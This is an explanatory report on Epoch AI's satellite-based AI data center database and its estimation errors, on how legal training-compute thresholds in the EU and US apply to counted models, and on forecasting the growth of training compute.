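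144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 ≈ 211.7 million watts

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, but this confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each building, well under half its cooling capacity, and the site's summary doesn't explain the gap. Spare cooling towers could account for some of it.

Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Its predictions were nearly perfect in the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, and between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value where it had some other figure for comparison. But staff had adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before they did, so the model will probably be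 somewhat less accurate on new sites.

A further analysis found an 80 percent chance that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, or between 74 and 144 megawatts for a building recorded at 103 megawatts. This range doesn't account for uncertainty about which chips are installed. B200s provide about 1.8 times as many H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt as H100s do, so assuming the wrong chip generation could cause a larger error than miscounting the cooling fans.

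The worst published mistake came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, staff mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They knew this was unrealistic for a building that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. A similar mistake would be much harder to notice if it produced a believable number. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

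According to a Federation of American Scientists report, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking compute because it is hard to determine the number, type or power use of chips from them. The report, whose author had worked on Epoch AI's project, argues that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. It also notes that Epoch AI's published method explains the power calculations but not how to read the images, although every site's record links to a spreadsheet with its calculations.

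### Working out when a building starts

An image can show that a building is finished but not whether the chips inside are running. At Abilene, Epoch AI's staff looked for clues such as neatly parked cars, which suggest that regular workers have replaced construction crews.

On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings were operational, with about 500,000 H100 equivalents. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were running, which is the capacity of two buildings. The database now lists the third and fourth buildings as operational from 23 May, so the April estimate was about twice what it now records for that date.

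The database later erred in the other direction, undercounting the buildings at Abilene. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six, but the database listed only four until 28 October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The database counts the last two buildings, which make up a quarter of the site's recorded capacity, as operational from 1 November, although Oracle had given no date for them. Staff extrapolated that date by comparing the eighth building's progress in March with the third building's the previous September and assuming that the eighth would take equally long to finish.

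When Epoch AI launched the database, it predicted that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of total facility power in July 2026 and that Meta's Prometheus would do so in May. Its later records show that Abilene passed one gigawatt in November and that Prometheus was still at about 810 megawatts around the start of December, assuming the default PUE. Its prediction for Colossus 2, xAI's data center in Memphis, was much closer. Epoch AI expected 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and the newer copy of its main page lists 1.475 million.

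### Coverage of the world total

| Date | Sites | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | About 15% |
| March 2026 | Not given | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 96 | 46% (90% interval: 30% to 79%) |

The first 13 sites, all in the United States, had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chip makers had delivered. The March figure for this share comes from an Epoch AI analysis that another website has copied under the title *Largest AI Data Center*. The analysis divides the 5.2 million H100e in operation by the 20.2 million sold through the end of 2025, assuming that chips enter use three months after they are sold.

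Between September and December, the database gained ten sites but only two percentage points of coverage. Chip makers keep adding to the world total, so Epoch AI has to record new capacity quickly to keep its coverage from falling. The December interval is also wide, with missing capacity ranging from about a quarter of the recorded capacity (at 79 percent coverage) to more than twice as much (at 30 percent).

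Coverage could stay below 100 percent even if staff found every eligible site. The world total counts chips sold since 2022, and some are in older buildings that the inclusion rule leaves out. Data centers under 100 megawatts are also numerous and harder to find, and together they could hold a significant amount of compute.

Epoch AI's database is more complete for the largest data centers, because Epoch AI searched for those first and thinks it has probably missed few of them. Using this data, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months and the IT power of the largest site every ten months. Missing a few medium-sized data centers would not change either trend.

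The data are less complete on who uses the capacity. Ninety percent of the records list an owner and 74 percent list a user, and some of those entries are labeled "speculative". Anthropic had contracts for about 15 gigawatts of compute in October 2026, but *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of the company by the advocacy group Better Data Center Project, could link only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that to particular sites.

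### Datasets that depend on each other

Epoch AI's datasets on chips and data centers draw on each other. The world total in the coverage estimate comes from the chip sales data. When a data center's chips are undisclosed, Epoch AI infers them from its data on who owns which chips, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips.

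Epoch AI's chip ownership estimates in turn draw partly on its data center analysis, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The figure for xAI comes mainly from the estimated capacity of its two Colossus sites, and the figure for Amazon comes partly from its campuses. To avoid circularity, Epoch AI infers chip types only from the ownership data that doesn't come from data centers. This rule is sensible, but the datasets are still not independent evidence for each other.

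The overestimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips by You and colleagues is an example of how an error can spread. It started from the sizes of two campuses, which came from satellite analysis and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales now relies mainly on Amazon's disclosure and uses the campuses as supporting evidence.

The overcount also affected both the numerator and the denominator of the coverage estimate. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e from the world total. If half of that had been at the two campuses, applying the correction to the November 2025 figures would lower coverage from 16.7 percent (2.5 ÷ 15) to 15.0 percent (2.15 ÷ 14.3). The effect is small because the two errors partly cancel. An overcount of chips outside the recorded sites would have made coverage look too low instead.

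A check between two datasets can also fail for simpler reasons, such as a wrong power figure. Epoch AI tested its estimate for CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, against the ratio of compute to power at Abilene. It used 590 megawatts as Abilene's IT power in March 2026, which gave 864 H100e per megawatt and a total of 734,000 for CoreWeave, reasonably close to its main estimate of 781,000. But 590 megawatts appears to be the total facility power of four buildings, whose IT power is only 412 megawatts. Using 412 megawatts gives about 1,240 H100e per megawatt and more than a million for CoreWeave. The close match was a coincidence, and Abilene's ratio was a poor guide anyway because many of CoreWeave's chips are older and less efficient.

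### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The clusters dataset withheld the names of Chinese sites, but the newer database identifies them. The most detailed published example is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its buildings have too few cooling towers for powerful AI servers. The cooling model gave 286 megawatts of IT power for the remaining four buildings. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a tower. In others, some fans had colored "ghosts", a sign that the blades were moving while the satellite took the picture. The researchers concluded from clues like these that three of the four buildings were operating.

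Epoch AI records only 170 megawatts for those three buildings and 216 for all four. These figures are lower because only about 76 percent of server racks in the wider development area are reportedly in use, which reduces 286 megawatts for all four buildings to about 217. Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier than the area's average. If they were full, the estimate of compute would be nearly a third higher.

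Cottier and Bye inferred the types of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They estimated that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Counting each 910C as roughly 0.76 H100 equivalents (H100e), the campus has an estimated 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Its 910Cs would be about 11 percent of all 910Cs sold by March 2026, which is plausible, but the campus count and the sales total rely on the same sales estimates.

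Horinger had 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity at the time, but about 18 percent of its IT power, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. The comparison with Colossus 2 also goes out of date quickly. Horinger's computing capacity is 5.5 percent of the latest figure for Colossus 2.

On the day it revised Horinger, Epoch AI also cut its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but staff had revised the list of chips, which now included more than 80,000 of Nvidia's slow H20s. Projections can shift even more, as when a different mix of future chips reduced the projected capacity of a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 1.4 million H100e, nearly as much as Colossus 2 has today. The data center changelog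 lists old and new values for major changes, unlike the one for AI models, so readers can tell whether an estimate moved because of construction or because staff reassessed the site.

Naming a Chinese site could still lead somebody to take sources about it offline, which was the old reason for hiding the names. Satellite images only partly remove this risk, because the Horinger estimates also use Huawei's documentation, the reported rate of rack use and a local government announcement about the fourth building.

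### Reuse and security

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* introduced the map to a wider audience soon after its launch.

Prometheus has a capacity of 691 megawatts, which 404 Media described as the amount it uses. According to Epoch AI, these data centers typically consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. The difference matters to residents who want to know the effect on their electricity supply. Only 15 percent of the dated entries include an estimate of water use, so residents worried about water will find less information.

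Epoch AI had found 15 percent of AI compute, and about 85 percent was missing. Jacobs reversed these shares in a news report, *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, writing that hidden facilities accounted for roughly 15 percent.

The tracker described in *Data Center Data Sources* combines Epoch AI's data files with federal environmental records and California permits. GDELT Cloud includes the same data in its paid subscriptions, which Epoch AI's license allows, and links each company to its data centers, models and chips.

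Publishing this data could also help attackers. The records include street addresses for 82 of the 96 sites, and the annotated images label substations and generators. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes Iranian missile and drone strikes that hit Amazon facilities in the Middle East, and predicts that large data center campuses will become high-value targets.

Nobody appears to have published a security or privacy objection to Epoch AI's map in particular. The closest Epoch AI has come to a defense is a comment by its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain, who told 404 Media that insiders already have a lot of proprietary data and many other people do not. Most of the sources are public, and a capable military could find a gigawatt campus without help, but a single file with addresses and labeled images would save a less capable attacker time. The privacy concern is weaker because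 the records describe companies and buildings, not private individuals.

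## Compute thresholds in law: counting the models above a line

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. None of the laws below requires developers to publish the compute figure that determines whether they are covered, so outsiders mostly have to rely on public estimates to count the models above a threshold.

### The thresholds

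| Text | Threshold in operations | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | In force, with duties since August 2025 |
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | 10²³ | The Commission takes this as a sign that a model is general-purpose | Not binding |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Developers had to report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
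| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers must make safety disclosures and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's law | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

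The lower figure of 10²³ comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). To count as general-purpose, a model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

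President Biden's order of October 2023 also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. It did not specify a number format, so reaching that threshold would have taken about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or about 51,000 at 8-bit. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first publicly known model above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, came out a month later.

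California's law defines a frontier model by compute alone, but its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

### Which operations and models count

A model's legal compute total can differ from its figure in a database even if both are accurate. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, while Epoch AI leaves out synthetic data generation. If that generation added 25 percent, as with Microsoft's phi-4, a model recorded at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cross the European threshold with a legal total of about 1.1 × 10²⁵. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not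 mention synthetic data.

The laws also need a rule for modified models. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's approach, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out the original figure and the model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. An outside company that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 would have used about 6 percent of the pretraining chip-hours, far below the limit, even though it would have greatly changed what the model could do.

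### Where officials have used public data

The legal texts don't show that public compute data shaped these laws, although claims that it did are easy to find. Recital 111 gives reasons for using compute as a measure but cites no dataset for the number, and the American texts don't name a source either. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is about twice the European threshold, which fits the idea that lawmakers wanted to cover models of that class. This is an inference from the numbers, and no one has proven that Epoch AI's data determined the threshold.

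The evidence of official use is better for the period after the AI Act was written. In its questions and answers about the Act, the European Commission cites Epoch AI for the estimate that a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) also published an outside study of the threshold, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which used Epoch AI's data to show how training compute had grown, compare ways of estimating it and forecast how many models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission (2025), the JRC's expert work informed the July guidelines.

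The study's main recommendation was to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission has not done so. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, was one of the four authors, although Epoch AI has a rule against recommending policies. The study states that it does not represent an endorsement by any author's organization. The EU's AI Office has also been a client of Epoch AI.

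Britain has no compute threshold in law, but an official at its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave "support and input" to Epoch AI's forecasting tool for thresholds. The tool's acknowledgments don't describe what the official contributed.

### How many models are above each threshold

The best count of models above 10²³ FLOP is 521, the number that had Epoch AI's large-scale flag in November 2026. Some of these models, such as specialized scientific ones, would not be general-purpose under European law.

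Epoch AI has a separate list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The list includes no models released after mid-2025, so it misses more than a year of releases. Epoch AI also identified 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance. If all 22 were above the threshold, the total would be 55.

Of the 33 models on the list, 25 have a compute figure. The other eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are there because of their performance and their developers' resources. Two listed models have figures above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. A third model above 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4, is missing from the list.

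Several entries on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP depend on judgment calls. Inflection AI wrote that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which the company said used 10²⁵. The EU AI Act's threshold requires compute "greater than" 10²⁵, so neither figure meets it. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Epoch AI says it does not count releases built on a listed model, but it lists o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o, their reported base model.

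### How estimation errors affect the count

A model recorded at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labeled Likely has a 90 percent interval from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶, so the record alone can't show whether the model is below both the European and American thresholds, between them, or above both.

It can still give rough probabilities. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. These are the chances for a model recorded at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

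| Label | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ | Chance of exceeding 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 95% | 4% |
| Likely | 78% | 19% |
| Speculative | 70% | 28% |

The list of 33 models uses its own labels, with nine models marked "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". If high-precision means within a factor of three, only four of the nine are certain to have reached 10²⁵ FLOP: Llama 3.1 405B, Behemoth, Grok 2 and Grok 3. If low-precision means within a factor of ten, all 14 of those models could be below that threshold.

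That test is probably too strict for some models. For example, the narrower interval in Epoch AI's notes on GPT-4 implies a chance of about 90 percent that the model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. But Mistral Large, at 1.1 × 10²⁵, is a close call, since an error of 10 percent could put it below the threshold.

Even when overestimates and underestimates of compute are equally likely, they tend to make the count too high. Near the top of the range, more models usually lie just below a threshold than just above it, so more are wrongly counted as above it than as below it. Models missing from the dataset make the count too low, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

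### Forecasting the count

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes a forecasting tool that first projects the largest training run of each year:

largest run = spending on hardware × speed per dollar × duration

The starting values for 2025 were about $3 billion, $24,000 to $48,000 per H100 with its share of servers and networking, and 100 days. At $36,000 per chip, that is about 83,000 H100s. With 16-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, they would do:

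83,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is close to the estimate for Grok 3. In the median scenario, the largest run then grows 4.6 times a year.

The tool next estimates the distribution of model sizes relative to the largest model, using notable models from 2010 to 2024. It adjusts this distribution to match the number of models expected to use more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. Finally, it draws a sample of models for each year (162 for 2030 in the median scenario) and counts how many exceed each threshold. Models built on the same training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, count as one.

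Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also starts from Epoch AI's notable models. It projects how much compute developers will use for training, divides that compute among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and counts the models above each threshold. Because both forecasts start from the same data, any agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they used separate data.

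| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10²⁵ | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) |

The first range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it. There is also reason for some skepticism about Epoch AI's highest figure, because training alone in that scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, whereas Epoch AI expected all AI data centers together to use around 100 that year. Epoch AI called the scenario plausible but unlikely.

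Epoch AI tested a simpler version of its method on past data, extending the trend in training compute directly instead of projecting spending and chip prices. Its forecasts of the number of new models above each of four high thresholds were off by an average of five models two years ahead and 8.5 models five years ahead. An average error of five is large for the highest thresholds, which few models exceeded.

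So far, public estimates show far fewer models above 10²⁶ FLOP than forecast. The median scenario had ten by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The estimates described above support only three, which is fewer than even the conservative scenario had. At 4.6-fold growth from Grok 3, the largest run would have reached about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by now, but the largest known run is still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

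Part of the gap may be real, because developers put more effort into post-training in 2025. But missing disclosures probably account for much of it. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about a month at 40 percent utilization, and OpenAI alone was using about 17 times that capacity at the end of 2025. Leading developers could easily have trained many such models without publishing enough information to estimate their compute.

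It is too early to judge Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP. There were 33 models above that threshold in mid-2025, and developers would have to release between 20 and 78 a year until the end of 2028 to reach the forecast range. They released an average of about 14 a year from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to mid-2025.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as chips get cheaper and training runs grow. A law could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no sharp increase. In the first half of 2025, four released models had estimated training compute within a factor of ten of Grok 3's, and up to five more without estimates may have been in that range. This is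 roughly consistent with the forecast.

Erben and colleagues suggest either a moving threshold like this one or a review twice a year. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so the regulator has time to examine each one. They say the threshold should rise if society learns to cope with a certain level of capability or the regulator runs short of staff, but fall if the aim is to cover every model with that capability, because better methods achieve the same results with less compute.

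The second effect could be very large. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model three years later with between 7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A threshold that rises with the largest run would not cover the newer model, even if regulators had considered the same capabilities risky three years earlier.

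A moving threshold also makes the count depend on the estimate for the largest model. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. Five models with public estimates are above it, including Grok 4, and two are exactly on it. The Grok 4 estimate builds on the one for Grok 3. If both were three times too high, the threshold would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵, and 18 models would be above it. A regulator with confidential reports could measure the largest run more accurately, but developers still couldn't know in advance whether a competitor's larger model would take them out of scope.

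The existing laws use fixed numbers that officials can revise. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to change the law to adopt them.

### Compute as a measure of risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones released a year or two earlier because of better data and training methods. Techniques used after training can also improve a model without adding much to its training compute. She concluded that thresholds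 as governments were using them would probably fail to reduce risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of objection in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They agree that compute is a crude measure and should not by itself determine what a developer has to do. They recommend it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, whereas a benchmark score is available only once the model exists. Regulators can also check compute without seeing a model's design, and it is hard to build a highly capable model with very little of it.

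Later models have strengthened Hooker's objection. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests with training compute well under half of the European threshold, while Epoch AI believes o1 exceeded it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They also write that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any particular task. That is a serious weakness of compute thresholds if the concern is one dangerous skill, such as helping to design a pathogen.

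Even so, a compute threshold can be a useful first filter if it is right often enough to save work, and compute still separates the leading models from the thousands of small ones. The harm from its mistakes depends on the rest of the law. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model like R1 despite its low compute, and the developer of a large but unremarkable model can ask for an exception. California's law has no equivalent way to cover a capable model below 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold alone excludes it.

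The AI Act originally regulated AI systems by how people use them, regardless of the underlying technology. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that thresholds based on compute alone depart significantly from this approach.

### What developers report and what outsiders can check

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this duty can arise before training starts, because developers have to allocate compute well in advance. The notification must include the estimated compute and how the developer estimated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

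In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission lets developers use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30 percent. This margin is far tighter than the factor of three for Epoch AI's highest-confidence label, but a developer with its own training logs should be able to meet it. Even so, the choice of method can matter near a threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula based on parameters and tokens, and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. The same difference of about 7 percent would move a model from 9.5 × 10²⁴ to just over 10²⁵.

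Most of this information stays confidential. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), developers must keep technical documentation that includes training compute and give it to the AI Office on request, and officials must protect trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training data, which need not mention compute. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Act doesn't require the list to include compute figures.

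California makes even less information about compute public. Developers of frontier models must publish a report with each new model that includes details such as its intended uses and release date. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Neither report has to state the training compute, and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Developers therefore decide for themselves whether they have passed 10²⁶ operations.

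Outside data can test such a decision only when the estimate is far from the threshold. If a developer treated a model like Grok 3 as below 10²⁶ operations, the public estimate would be a good reason to question that, since the estimate would have to be more than four times too high for the developer to be right. But if Mistral had calculated 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Mistral Large, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would not contradict that figure.

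Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also compare a developer's hardware figures with its parameter and token counts, investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protect whistleblowers. To find undeclared training runs, regulators could keep a database of large clusters and their owners, similar to those Epoch AI publishes.

A database of data centers would do little to help enforce the European threshold, however. About 3,300 H100s can do 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI's data center database concentrates on sites with room for roughly 70,000 H100s, so such a run could use less than 5 percent of one site and be invisible in a satellite image. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need nearly half the site, but an image still couldn't show whether the chips were training one model or serving customers. Cloud companies have records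 that could help show which, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand them.

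## Forecasting AI progress from compute data

The simplest forecast from compute data extends a past growth rate into the future. Growth rates for training compute published since 2018 range from about 2x to 12x per year, mostly because researchers included different models.

### Fitting a growth rate

Training compute grows by multiplication, so researchers fit a straight line to its logarithm:

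log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here *C* is a model's training compute in FLOP and *t* is its release date in years. With a slope of *b*, compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year and doubles every 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ b months. A slope of 0.7 means growth of about 5 times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

If every compute estimate were three times too high, the trend line would shift but its slope would not change. The slope changes only if the errors differ between early and late models. To measure the effect of random errors, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their line 1,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of their models and multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. For models from 2012 to 2022, the doubling time was 5.7 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.9 to 6.7. The interval does not account for how the models were chosen, which can matter much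 more.

### How the choice of models changes the rate

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. It included well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. The series ended with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind that used far more compute than almost any system before them.

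Within weeks, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) objected that experiments growing at this pace would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI also expected cost to end the trend eventually, but cautioned against being confident that this would happen soon. Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings.

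Sevilla and colleagues reran the analysis for OpenAI's period with 31 models and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the larger dataset does not explain their slower rate. From December 2017 to February 2022, the doubling time was 4.5 months. A single trend line through the whole decade gives 5.7 months, which is slower than either part, because the line for the second period starts about 20 times lower than the line for the first period ends. The AlphaGo systems had pulled up the end of the first line.

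Sevilla and colleagues preferred to divide the models into two groups. Regular models doubled their compute every 5.7 months, while a small group of unusually large ones, starting in late 2015, doubled every 9.9 months. They first picked out the large models by eye and then found a statistical cutoff that matched. Other cutoffs changed the large models' doubling time only slightly, but the researchers were not confident that the two groups were distinct.

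In 2024, Epoch AI replaced this division with a simpler rule and counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at its release. With three times as many compute estimates as in 2022, it found these rates:

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
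| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest, with those systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

Estimated compute growth is either 4.2 or 3.3 times a year, depending on whether the analysis includes two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Over five years, the two rates produce forecasts that differ by more than a factor of three. Epoch AI excluded the systems because most of their compute went into simulating games, which is a reasonable judgment call for forecasting language models.

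The growth rate of 9.5 times a year for language models has the same weakness as OpenAI's 2018 figure. Language models started out small and grew faster until they caught up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020. Their growth then slowed to about 5 times a year.

The current figure is also 5 times a year, with a 90 percent interval from 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It is measured since 2020 among the five largest language models at any time. Epoch AI also publishes a rate of 4.4 times a year, which doesn't conflict with this figure because it covers a wider selection of models since 2010.

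Following only the largest models could also bias the estimated growth rate. If developers train more models each year, the largest will tend to be larger even if typical models stay the same size. In the 2024 analysis, though, Epoch AI found about the same growth rate whether it followed only the largest model or the top 20.

### Two years ahead at each rate

The largest known training run, Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $490 million. The table projects the compute and cost of the largest run two years ahead. The cost projection assumes that performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023.

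| Rate | Growth per year | Largest run after two years (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 11.5 times | 6.7 × 10²⁸ | $29 billion |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular models | 4.3 times | 9.3 × 10²⁷ | $4.1 billion |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 2.3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | $1.2 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 5 times | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | $5.5 billion |
| Epoch AI, 90 percent interval | 4 to 6 times | 8 × 10²⁷ to 1.8 × 10²⁸ | $3.5 to $7.9 billion |

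The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of 25 after only two years. Hardware data can help forecasters choose between them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's speed at 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, the whole site would take about 164 days to perform 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is long but feasible. It would take about two years and five months to perform 6.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

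The 2024 analysis recommended forecasting future growth at 4 to 5 times a year. The largest training run at the time was Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 was released 19 months later, when growth at the recommended rates would have brought the largest run to between 4.5 × 10²⁶ and 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4 falls within that range, though it depends partly on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up.

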